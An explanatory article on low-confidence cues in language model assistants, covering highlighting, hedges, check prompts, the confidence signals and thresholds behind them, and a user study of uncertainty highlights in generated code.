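# Low-confidence cues in language model assistants: highlighting, hedges and prompts to verify

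## What low-confidence cues are and what they are meant to change

A language model assistant's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. A low-confidence cue is a signal an assistant shows when it estimates that an answer, or part of one, may be wrong. Designers add these cues so that people will check an answer before acting on it. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from human-computer interaction experiments in which people answer questions with an assistant's help.

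Two of those experiments used the same question. In July 2023, for *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked Microsoft's Copilot in Bing whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone for treating acne. Copilot wrongly answered yes and listed four links. It added that the drug mainly treats heart failure and high blood pressure, and that doctors sometimes prescribe it for acne as well. Those details are true, and they make the false answer sound well informed.

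A designer could attach a cue to this answer in three ways.

- **Highlight:** a visual mark (shading, colour or underline) on the words, claims or code that the system judges uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used the same question with a longer answer from the model GPT-4o mini, which also wrongly began with a yes. They shaded the background of the words in red, darker where the model was less certain. A well-placed highlight would fall on the claim of FDA approval and leave the sentence about blood pressure clear.
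- **Hedge:** a phrase inside the answer that expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues replaced the opening "Yes" with "I'm not sure, but it seems like" and left every other word alone.
- **Check prompt:** a message that asks the user to verify the answer, shown because confidence in it is low. Under the spironolactone answer it might read: "Confidence in this answer is low. Look at the FDA label before you rely on it."

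A highlight shows the user where to look. A hedge expresses doubt about the whole statement, so the user has to find the weak part. A check prompt leaves the statement's wording unchanged and adds a request to check it.

A static disclaimer, such as a notice that AI can make mistakes, is not a low-confidence cue because it appears with every answer, whatever the confidence. It may make users more cautious in general, but it appears under both the wrong answer about spironolactone and a right answer about shingles, so it cannot help them tell the two apart. Source links also appear regardless of confidence, but they give the user something to check. In the version that Villavicencio and colleagues showed, the list under the wrong "yes" included the title "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". A reader who knows that "off-label" means outside the approved uses could have caught the error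 from the title alone.

### The estimate behind a cue

A cue needs some estimate of confidence to trigger it, and two kinds recur in the studies. The first is the generation probability. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word ("uncertainty" might be split into "un", "certain" and "ty"). At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the generation probability is the one it gave to the token it produced. A low value means that the model had other plausible ways to continue, not that the token is likely to be a mistake. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable in a program. Many names would work, so any one of them gets a low probability even though none of them is an error.

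The other kind is stated confidence, which the model reports about its own answer in words or as a number. Villavicencio and colleagues obtained it by prompting the model to attach a percentage to its response.

Either estimate is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of answers given 80% confidence are right. The percentages that Villavicencio and colleagues displayed illustrate what can go wrong. The model gave 55% uncertainty to its wrong spironolactone answer, 52% to a right answer about uveitis (an eye inflammation), and only 42% to a wrong answer about blood clots and the contraceptive Ocella. A cue set to appear above 50% uncertainty would have flagged the right uveitis answer and left the wrong Ocella answer unmarked. A handful of answers cannot establish how well calibrated a model is, but any real cue will sometimes make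 both mistakes.

Users also disagree on what confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI tools daily or weekly. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between readings within one interview. The interviewees did share a use for the percentage. One said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is close to what designers hope a cue will do.

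### Four outcomes, two of them errors

An assistant's answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Acceptance here means that the user's final answer is the same as the assistant's; many papers call this agreement. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, arrange the possibilities in a grid:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
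|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct reliance on the assistant | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Overreliance is accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A good cue leads people to reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, without changing how they respond to right answers.

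Both rows matter because a cue can reduce overreliance and still make users less accurate. Let *r* be the share of the assistant's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that users accept, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they accept. The overreliance rate is *b* and the underreliance rate is 1 − *a*. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the user's accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*). Suppose a cue makes people warier of every answer, and both acceptance rates fall by the same amount *d*. Accuracy then changes by (1 − 2*r*)*d*, which is zero if the assistant is right half the time and becomes a larger loss as *r* rises above that. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and acceptance falls by ten percentage points, users become eight points less accurate, even though they accept fewer wrong answers.

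Using the grid requires knowing which answers are right and treating each as wholly right or wholly wrong. The spironolactone answer is hard to classify this way, since one of its two sentences is true. Passi and colleagues also relay an objection from Fok and Weld, who argue for judging reliance by what the user could have expected. It makes sense for someone who has historically been 60% accurate on a task to defer to an AI that is 99.999% accurate, yet the grid would still count this as overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. This is a fair objection to blaming users, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a cue reduces accepted errors still needs to count them, and the grid provides that count.

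### How a cue can do harm

A cue is meant to lower trust in one answer, but it may also cause blanket distrust, in which users accept fewer of the assistant's answers in general, including correct answers and answers without a cue. False alarms can cause this when users don't check the flagged answers, because they learn only that the assistant is often unsure. Users who check several flagged answers and find them all correct have reason to ignore the cue instead. Cues can also make the assistant itself seem less trustworthy. One participant who saw the first-person hedges of Kim and colleagues called the system "very non-committal in its answers" and did not feel able to trust it.

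People do not always generalise in this way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible output from ChatGPT. Among those who used such tools, 49% said that their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some respondents said they trusted the assistant for everyday questions but not for important ones, and the researchers conclude that errors lead to trust that varies with context, not to blanket mistrust. A few did generalise, including one who wrote, after seeing the survey's example of a false answer, that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". These are self-reports about meeting errors, so they are only indirect evidence about cues, but they suggest that a reminder of fallibility can lower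 some users' trust in every answer and other users' trust in only some answers.

Answer abandonment is dropping the assistant's answer without checking it, by leaving the question or turning elsewhere. A cue can cause it because doubt is easier to raise than to resolve. The hedge on the spironolactone answer signals that the answer may be wrong but doesn't give the right one, and finding out takes several minutes with a drug label. Someone in a hurry may just close the window. Drawing on earlier research, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about it.

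Leaving cues out also has drawbacks. Passi and colleagues describe users who form wrong ideas of what a system can do, lose trust as errors accumulate and eventually abandon the product. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed imagined seeing low confidence on an answer that proved right, and found this confusing but acceptable. They were less forgiving of high confidence on a wrong answer, and one said that they would probably not use AI again. Eight people imagining a situation is thin evidence, but it does mean that designers cannot treat leaving cues out as the safe default.

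### The usual experiment

Many studies of cues use a judge-advisor set-up, in which a participant sees a question with an assistant's answer and then submits their own final answer. Researchers show different participants different versions of the assistant's answer and compare how often participants accept each one.

Kim and colleagues, for example, recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 404 after quality checks. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. One group saw plain answers from the assistant. Two groups saw the same answers with a hedge on half of them, worded in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") for one group and impersonally ("It's unclear, but") for the other. A fourth group had no assistant. Participants could follow the links, search the web or ask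 a friend. For each question they gave a final answer, rated their confidence in it and in the assistant's answer, and named their sources, while the software recorded time and clicks.

The assistant was right on four questions and wrong on four, and the correct answer was "yes" for four and "no" for four, so always agreeing with it or always answering "yes" would be right only half the time. The study included a group without an assistant because people who accept the assistant's answer may have reached it on their own. That group gave the assistant's answer an estimated 58.4% of the time without seeing it, compared with 80.9% for people who saw it without a low-confidence cue, and only the difference reflects the assistant's influence.

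Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. This separates people's reactions to a hedge from the method that triggers it. The study does not show how much hedges would help if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, as they must for a deployed cue to be useful.

Some researchers also collect participants' own answers, to see who changes their mind. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 responses that physicians gave unaided with their responses to the same cases with a model's help. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up a correct judgement for a false one roughly a third of the time.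 The second estimate is much less certain than the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. Kim and colleagues could not use this method because they had chosen questions that participants could not answer alone.

Programmers rarely accept or reject a block of code whole, so studies of programming need other measures. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers imperfect code and measured how long they took, which tokens they edited and how many automated tests the finished code passed.

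This set-up mostly does not measure answer abandonment, because participants are paid to submit a "yes" or "no" to every question and cannot give up on one as a user at home can.

### From OpenAI's playground to today's assistants

The idea of marking a machine's doubtful output is older than chatbots. Spell checkers do something close to it, and Lank and colleagues found in handwriting recognition that highlighting errors slowed people down and cut the error rate. An early version for language models was an option in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, to colour tokens by high or low generation probability. Sun and colleagues then proposed a wavy line under lines of code that the model was unsure of. The programmers they consulted also wanted to see alternative code, why the model was unsure and how unsure it was. When Vasconcelos and colleagues ran their study, they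 knew of no earlier experiment that had tested whether colouring by generation probability helped anyone.

In 2026 the large consumer assistants show few low-confidence cues by default. Zhou and colleagues write that popular products still rely largely on generic disclaimers, and Villavicencio and colleagues call such warnings ubiquitous on the major platforms. Warren and colleagues write that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now commonly link to sources, but that the links sometimes misrepresent a source or point to one that does not exist. Models also write hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" without any special interface. Kim and colleagues cite 2022 work by Mielke and colleagues which found that such phrases matched accuracy poorly, so they give the user little help in deciding which answers to check. All of these researchers describe commercial products only as background to their own experiments,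 so a designer who needs the exact defaults of one assistant would do better to check the product itself.

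## Choosing the signal and the threshold that trigger a cue

A low-confidence cue appears when a signal passes a threshold, and the designer has to choose both. The signal is a number for each answer, or part of one, that should be higher when the content is more likely to be wrong. It can come from the probability the model assigned to the text it generated, the model's stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, a separately trained error predictor, or a check of the answer against retrieved sources.

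A good trigger has to rate wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones, which is a different requirement from calibration. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and states 90% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold flags either all of the answers or none. If it instead states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, it is overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would flag all the errors and no right answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a score can be useful for ranking without being a well-calibrated probability. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the signal rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration also matters if the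 interface shows the confidence number to users.

### Generation probability

A model produces this signal as a by-product of writing, so it costs almost nothing. It can mislead in both directions.

A correct token can be improbable because several good options share the probability, as with variable names. Vasconcelos and colleagues see the same problem in functions that a programmer could correctly write in several ways, and it also arises in ordinary prose. If a model gives "began" a probability of 0.45, "started" 0.40 and "commenced" 0.15, then "started" has an uncertainty of 0.60, although the sentence would be true and mean the same with any of the three words.

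A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it can assign a high probability to a false claim that resembles what people usually write. It can also do so because the claim fits what it has already written. The spironolactone answer opened with "Yes", which made a sentence about FDA approval the natural continuation. The tokens in that sentence could therefore have been highly probable even if "Yes" had been only slightly more probable than the alternatives. A highlight based on token probabilities might then mark "Yes" but not the false claim about approval.

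### From token probabilities to a word score

To mark whole words, a designer has to combine the scores of their pieces. Programming interfaces return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Villavicencio and colleagues dropped punctuation, averaged the log probabilities of each word's pieces and converted the average:

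uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

If a word is split into three tokens with log probabilities of −0.05, −1.20 and −0.10, the average is −0.45 and the word's uncertainty is 1 − exp(−0.45) = 0.36. The middle token's uncertainty is 1 − exp(−1.20) = 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the word unmarked, even though the model gave its middle token a probability of only 0.30.

Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens. Adding the three log probabilities instead gives −1.35, the log probability of the whole word, and an uncertainty of 0.74. But averaging can hide a single weak token, especially in longer text. In a sentence of 20 tokens where one token scores −1.20 and the other 19 score −0.05, the average is about −0.11 and the uncertainty only 0.10. If the weak token is a wrong dose or date, a sentence-level cue based on the average will miss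 it. A designer who wants to catch such errors can use the highest token uncertainty in the word or sentence instead, but this will cause more false alarms where several wordings would be equally acceptable.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence needs only a model's text output, so it works with any model. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes a typical method for sorting text into categories. The system gives the model the text and a proposed category, and prompts it for the probability from 0 to 100 that the category is correct, with no explanation. It repeats the prompt several times and averages the numbers.

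The confidence number a model states is generated text, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the answer. Ou and colleagues point out that asking a model to judge its own answer combines the uncertainty of answering with the uncertainty of judging. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods are often still overconfident about wrong answers, though they cite work in which step-by-step reasoning made a model's stated confidence more faithful.

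Models also tend to repeat the same few values. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models asked to forecast events often fell back on conservative or generic probabilities. This limits the choice of threshold. If most answers get 85% or 90%, no threshold flags a tenth of them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The system can also ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of low confidence. If the answers come from a fixed set of categories, it only has to count how many runs chose each one. Free text is harder because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, one of the methods that Ou and colleagues compared, uses a second model to group the sampled answers by meaning, then measures how spread out they are across the groups. This puts "began" and "started"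 in the same group, which removes the false alarm in the earlier example.

Agreement measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. If ten runs on the spironolactone question all opened with "Yes", the signal would show complete agreement and no cue would appear, even if that answer were wrong. Open questions cause the opposite failure. "Name a drug that treats acne" has many right answers, so the runs will disagree even when all of them are correct.

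Each extra run also costs as much as the first answer. This matters most with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In its guide to these models, OpenAI says they may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which it bills as output. Ten runs at 5,000 reasoning tokens each would use 50,000 tokens to decide whether one answer needs a cue. A designer might keep this signal for questions where an error would be serious.

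### Trained predictors and source checks

A separate model can be trained on examples to predict which outputs are wrong. The edit model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, for instance, predicts which tokens a programmer will change. Another example is a small model trained on answers that experts have marked right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that such models are often better calibrated than the confidence a language model states in words.

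The quality of the labels limits how good the predictor can be. In logs of user corrections, renaming a variable for taste can look the same as fixing a bug. More seriously, errors that nobody noticed don't appear in the logs at all. A predictor trained on corrections therefore learns most about the errors that users already catch, while a cue is supposed to help with the others. Expert labels avoid this problem but cost more, and the designer needs new ones when the assistant changes to another model or starts to receive different questions.

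A source check compares the answer with external documents. The system splits the answer into claims, searches the documents for each one, and uses a second model to judge whether the passages it finds support the claim. It adds a cue to any claim without support. This signal can catch a false claim that the model assigns high probability and repeats in every run.

The check's errors come from the search and the comparison. On the spironolactone question, a crude comparison would count the listed article on off-label use as support because its title names both the drug and the condition, even though "off-label" contradicts the claim of approval. A true claim that the collection doesn't cover will look doubtful. If the assistant wrote its answer from the same pages, the check will pass any mistakes in them.

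| Signal | What the designer needs | Extra work per answer | Smallest part it can mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | Token probabilities from the model | Almost none | One token |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | One more prompt, or several to average | One claim, if the prompt asks for a score per claim |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text output only | Several full answers and a comparison | One claim |
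| Trained predictor | Labelled examples of right and wrong output | One run of the predictor | Whatever unit the labels cover |
| Source check | A collection of trusted documents | A search and a comparison for each claim | One claim |

### How well the signals find errors in recent models

Ou and colleagues ran the widest of the recent comparisons, testing 21 methods on trivia questions, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. They scored each method on ranking, calibration, and how well it supports withholding the least certain answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, two methods based on agreement among repeated answers (Deg and EigV) ranked best overall. The probability of the whole generated answer came next and was the best of the methods that need only one answer.

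That second result is encouraging for a designer who can get token probabilities, because the signal takes much less computation than repeated sampling. The result also depends on the task. For the smaller models in the study, almost every method scored lower on the mathematics problems than on the other tasks by two of the three ranking measures. When the model judged its own answer, scores varied less from task to task and improved with model size. Within each family, the larger model's scores for stated confidence were about 10% higher than the smaller model's.

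That overall ranking comes from four small models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading assistants. Ou and colleagues also tested one large model, DeepSeek-V3. On average, the methods did better on it than on the small models for trivia and mathematics, but worse for programming. These results make agreement and whole-answer probability good first candidates for a designer, but the ranking could change on another model. The study gives no figure for source checks, since all the methods it classifies draw their signal from models and their outputs.

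*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compared models' stated confidence with confidence read from their token probabilities. Both matched the judgement of human forecasters poorly, and the difference between them was small and inconsistent. Models tuned for reasoning did better than their base versions. Forecasting is an unusually hard test because nobody knows the answer at the time, so the result is weak evidence of how either signal would perform on factual questions. But it suggests that a designer without access to token probabilities may not lose much by using stated confidence.

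Generation probability is harder to interpret in reasoning models. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model has no well-defined answer probability until it commits to an answer, and that the signal saturates once the answer appears in words. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the model will give B a probability near 1 in the final reply, whatever doubts came earlier. To avoid this with Gemini Flash 3 preview, the researchers cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and read the probability there. The model's accuracy at that point did not differ significantly from its accuracy after the full reasoning, so it had nearly finished deciding by then. The researchers worked on Google's own infrastructure, and most developers cannot interrupt a hosted model in this way.

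In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), researchers at Novo Nordisk and the University of Oxford converted successive stretches of a model's reasoning text into vectors that represent meaning, and measured how steadily these moved towards one of a set of candidate answers. This measure gave independent information about correctness in 16 of 18 test settings, and they report that it was more reliable than agreement among samples and took fewer resources to obtain. It was strongest just before the end of the reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions it reversed in the final stretch, another sign that the moment of answering is a poor time to measure confidence.

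Agreement is also awkward to apply to reasoning steps. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that repeated runs may go through different intermediate steps, and that the steps have no clear boundaries to compare. A cue on the final answer can avoid this problem by comparing only the final answers, but each run must still generate the full reasoning.

### Which models still return token probabilities

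A designer who builds on a company's hosted model can use generation probability only if the company returns it. The API feature is usually called "logprobs", and the large providers mostly do not offer it for their newest reasoning models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, developers can request token log probabilities (logprobs) from that model only when they set its reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before it answers, to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise tells developers to remove logprobs from requests that use reasoning. It adds that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so developers cannot get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject the setting. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still allow it, so designers using those models have to choose between reasoning and token probabilities.

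Turning reasoning off does not always restore full access to log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could get the log probability of each token the model chose, but on some models, requesting the most likely alternatives caused a server error. The word formula would still work on those models because it needs only the chosen token's log probability, but a signal that measures how probability is spread over the alternatives would not.

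Google has also stopped returning logprobs for its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer gave the values when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply on Google's forum was that the change was intended and applied to "3.X models". In an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users described requests that had worked until that day and then began to fail. A product whose cue relied on those requests would have lost it that day. The designer should therefore decide in advance what users see when the signal is missing, because showing nothing would make every answer look confident.

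Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists logprobs among the fields that it ignores.

Models that designers run themselves are the main exception. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* used three openly available models, run locally, and took the answer probability directly from the first token of the reply. The models were prompted to answer with a single letter or word and no reasoning, which makes that probability easiest to interpret.

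Signals taken from the reasoning text are similarly limited because OpenAI does not show developers its models' reasoning tokens. On most hosted reasoning models, developers are left with stated confidence, agreement among final answers, a predictor that works from the text, and a source check.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how many errors the cue catches and how many correct answers it marks. Suppose a designer tries two thresholds on 1,000 answers that experts have checked, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. These counts are invented.

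| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Total flags | 150 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are deserved | 40% | 23% |
| Wrong answers left unflagged | 40 | 20 |

A user who checks a flagged answer finds an error two times in five with the strict threshold and fewer than one time in four with the loose one. The loose threshold catches 20 more errors but adds 200 flags, so only 10% of the extra flags mark errors. That is the same as the error rate across all the answers, so checking the extra flagged answers finds errors no faster than checking answers at random. Whether catching the 20 errors is worth the extra flags depends on how users respond to flags, which only a test with users can show.

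The share of deserved flags also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that the cue flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags. Then the share of flags that are deserved is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The strict threshold flags 60% of wrong answers (*h* = 0.6) and 10% of right ones (*f* = 0.1). If the assistant were wrong on 30% of answers, 72% of the flagged answers would be wrong. If it were wrong on 2%, only 11% of them would be. Upgrading to a more accurate model can therefore make the cue less trustworthy, even if the signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

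The designer therefore needs labelled answers from the product itself, to the kinds of questions its users ask, and needs a new set when the model changes. The sample must also contain enough errors. With 100 wrong answers, an estimated catch rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, which is too wide to separate two similar thresholds. Since signals work better on some tasks than others, an assistant that handles both arithmetic and medical questions may need a separate threshold for each.

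Villavicencio and colleagues let participants adjust the threshold above which the display emphasised words, and some of the programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues asked for the same control. A reader checking a contract could lower the threshold and see more marks than someone skimming a summary. The designer still has to pick the starting value, which will stay in place for users who never adjust it.

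## Highlighting uncertain tokens in generated code

One wrong token can break a program and is easy to miss in a long block of generated code. In 2022 Vaithilingam and colleagues found that programmers had trouble reading and debugging suggestions from GitHub's Copilot, particularly long ones, and wanted the tool to mark the uncertain parts. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether such marks help, comparing marks based on generation probability with marks based on an edit model.

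### How the experiment worked

All 30 participants worked for one large US technology company and had some experience with Python. Half had used the language for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. In an hour-long video call, each person worked on three short problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. For each problem they received a completion, a block of code written from the instructions by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each completion contained errors, and participants had ten minutes to correct it. They could run the code and a set of unit tests, which check a program's output automatically, as often as they liked.

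Each participant saw one completion with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens with low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens that the edit model predicted programmers would change. The researchers randomised the order of the problems and which display went with which problem. Everyone received the same code for a given problem, so only the highlights differed.

The edit model in this study was a tally of programmers' edits. The researchers asked nine other programmers, six for each problem, to correct the Codex completions with the help of the unit tests. A token counted as edited if a programmer changed at least one of its characters, deleted it or commented it out (turned it into a note that the computer skips). Its edit probability was the share of the six who had edited it, so a token that five of them deleted had a probability of 5/6, or 0.83.

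The researchers matched the amount of highlighting in the two displays because more colour might itself help or distract. One display highlighted tokens that at least four of the six programmers had edited, a total of 203 characters across the three problems. The other highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a total of 205 characters. This threshold is generous, since it marks a token with a probability of 0.65 as uncertain even though that token is more likely than all its alternatives combined.

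The match holds for the total but not for each problem. Most of the edit-model highlights fell on Ugly Number, the problem where the earlier programmers had rewritten the most code, and the edit model marked very little on the other two.

### What each method marked

The Base 7 problem asks for a function that converts a whole number to base 7. For example, 100 is 2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 2 × 1, so the right output is "202". Codex's function did the conversion but appended an extra zero, which would make the output "2020". The edit model highlighted only the `0` that caused this, and deleting it was enough for the function to pass every unit test. The generation-probability highlights fell on correct words such as `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, which begin a new step in a program and so have several plausible alternatives.

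In Most Common Word, the function has to find the most frequent word in a paragraph, excluding banned words. Codex made two small mistakes: it used `List` without importing it, and it misused the `fromkeys` function. The edit model marked only these two mistakes. Generation probability marked `fromkeys` but not `List`, and it also marked a comment and some correct code.

The Ugly Number completion had mostly sound logic but used non-Python syntax, including `end` as a keyword and uncapitalized `true` and `false`. The generation-probability highlights did not cover these errors, probably because the errors were consistent with a completion that had begun in the style of another language. The edit model marked the errors and a block of unnecessary code.

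### Results

| Average per problem | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model | Differences between displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | Edit model faster than generation probability (significant) and than no highlights (marginal) |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | None significant |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | Fewer with edit model than with no highlights (significant) |
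| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% | Significant |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 | Significant |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | None significant |

The edit model's highlights had their clearest time advantage over generation-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They also saved about 40 seconds compared with plain code, which is what an assistant would otherwise show, but that difference fell just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.066). Generation-probability highlights gave no detectable benefit over plain code on time, tests passed or characters added.

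The ten-minute limit cut off 70% of participants in both the plain display and the generation-probability display, compared with 44% in the edit-model display, so the true differences in time may be larger than the table shows. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished early passed all the tests, regardless of display. The share of tests passed therefore mostly reflects who finished in time and is weak evidence of whether highlights stop people from accepting wrong code. With 30 participants, the study could also easily miss a real difference in test scores.

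The gap between 73.9% and 35.3% overstates how much the highlights changed what people did, because the edit model marks tokens that programmers tend to change anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore checked how often people left the same tokens unchanged without highlights. For the tokens that the edit model would have marked, the share was 53.5%, so highlighting them lowered it by about 18 percentage points. For the tokens with low generation probability, the share fell only from 76.8% without highlights to 73.9% with them, and one participant described the highlights as "noise" and ignored them.

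Marks on correct code rarely led people to change it, which is somewhat reassuring about false alarms. The downside was that people stopped paying attention to the marks.

Programmers seem to have edited unmarked code about as often with the highlights as without them, although the highlights may have led them to read it less carefully. In the edit-model display, 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived. In the plain display, 79.3% of all tokens survived, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked, which the published averages imply were roughly 23% of the total. Without them, survival in the plain display is also about 87%.

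### An edit model that had seen the answers

The edit model was close to an answer key because it recorded what six programmers had changed in the same three completions, using unit tests to check when they had succeeded. An assistant in everyday use writes new code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their set-up a best case, and the results are best read as an upper limit on what highlights of this kind can achieve.

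Even with near-ideal highlights, participants passed only half the tests, and on average they rated the highlights just below neutral. Some said the highlights pointed them to the right place but they did not know what to do there. One could not tell whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. These results apply to highlights alone, and a display that also explained the problem might do better.

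A real product would need a predictor that works on unfamiliar code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on the records that companies such as GitHub already keep of how programmers edit suggestions, but these records miss errors that nobody noticed. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, avoid this problem. They ran GPT-4o's solutions to 1,775 programming problems against hidden tests. When a solution failed, stronger models searched for the smallest repair that passed. Any token that the repair changed counted as wrong, whether or not a programmer would have noticed the error.

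They then trained a small classifier on the internal representations of a separate 0.5-billion-parameter code model as it processed the solution. This method needs only the text of the code, so it also works with hosted models. On problems similar to those in its training data, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 for identifying lines that needed repair, compared with 0.61 for generation probability. Asking a model to rate each line in words did almost as well, at 0.75, but those ratings were poorly calibrated.

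The classifier's advantage over generation probability nearly disappeared on realistic code. Gros and Devanbu trained it only on other kinds of problems, then tested it on functions from popular GitHub projects, where its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for generation probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues based their highlights on a tally, and the classifier's results show how far those highlights were from what a product could show on unfamiliar code. Gros and Devanbu did not test their marks on programmers, so nobody knows how people would respond to highlights of this quality.

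### When the marked spot is not the only fault

The Base 7 problem also shows a danger of good highlights. Deleting the highlighted `0` made the code pass all the unit tests, but the function still failed on one special case that the tests did not cover. Zero is the input that usually causes trouble in this problem. A typical solution repeatedly divides the number by 7 until it reaches zero, collecting a digit each time, so if the input is already zero, it returns an empty string instead of "0". A highlight can't mark this mistake because the mistake is a missing line of code.

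Eight participants submitted code with this fault: three of the nine with edit-model highlights on the problem, three of the ten with generation-probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made the mistake more common. The timing is more suggestive. Those with edit-model highlights submitted soonest, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 minutes for those with generation-probability highlights and 7.53 minutes for those with none. They may have fixed the marked spot, seen the tests pass and stopped looking, which would be overreliance on the highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this possibility but treat their analysis as exploratory.

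In interviews, several participants likewise said they assumed that code without highlights was correct. Any real predictor will leave some errors unmarked, so designers should tell users what a missing highlight means. To flag missing code, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a different mark, such as a margin note beside the line where something may be absent.

### What programmers asked for

After the three problems, the researchers showed participants five alternative designs and discussed them. Participants disliked a single confidence score for the whole completion because it would not help them find the error. One said a low score would probably lead them to "trash the entire thing" and write the code themselves. That would be answer abandonment, and it suggests that marking one part of the code may be safer than scoring all of it.

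Highlighting every doubtful token had the opposite problem of producing so many highlights that they became distracting. Some participants proposed highlighting a whole line instead, or a block of code that does one job. Participants also preferred shading to exact numbers. Almost all rejected a design that showed a percentage when the user pointed at a token, because they saw no use for the precision and had no attention to spare for it. Several liked shading of varying strength, which could show them where to start in a long piece of code.

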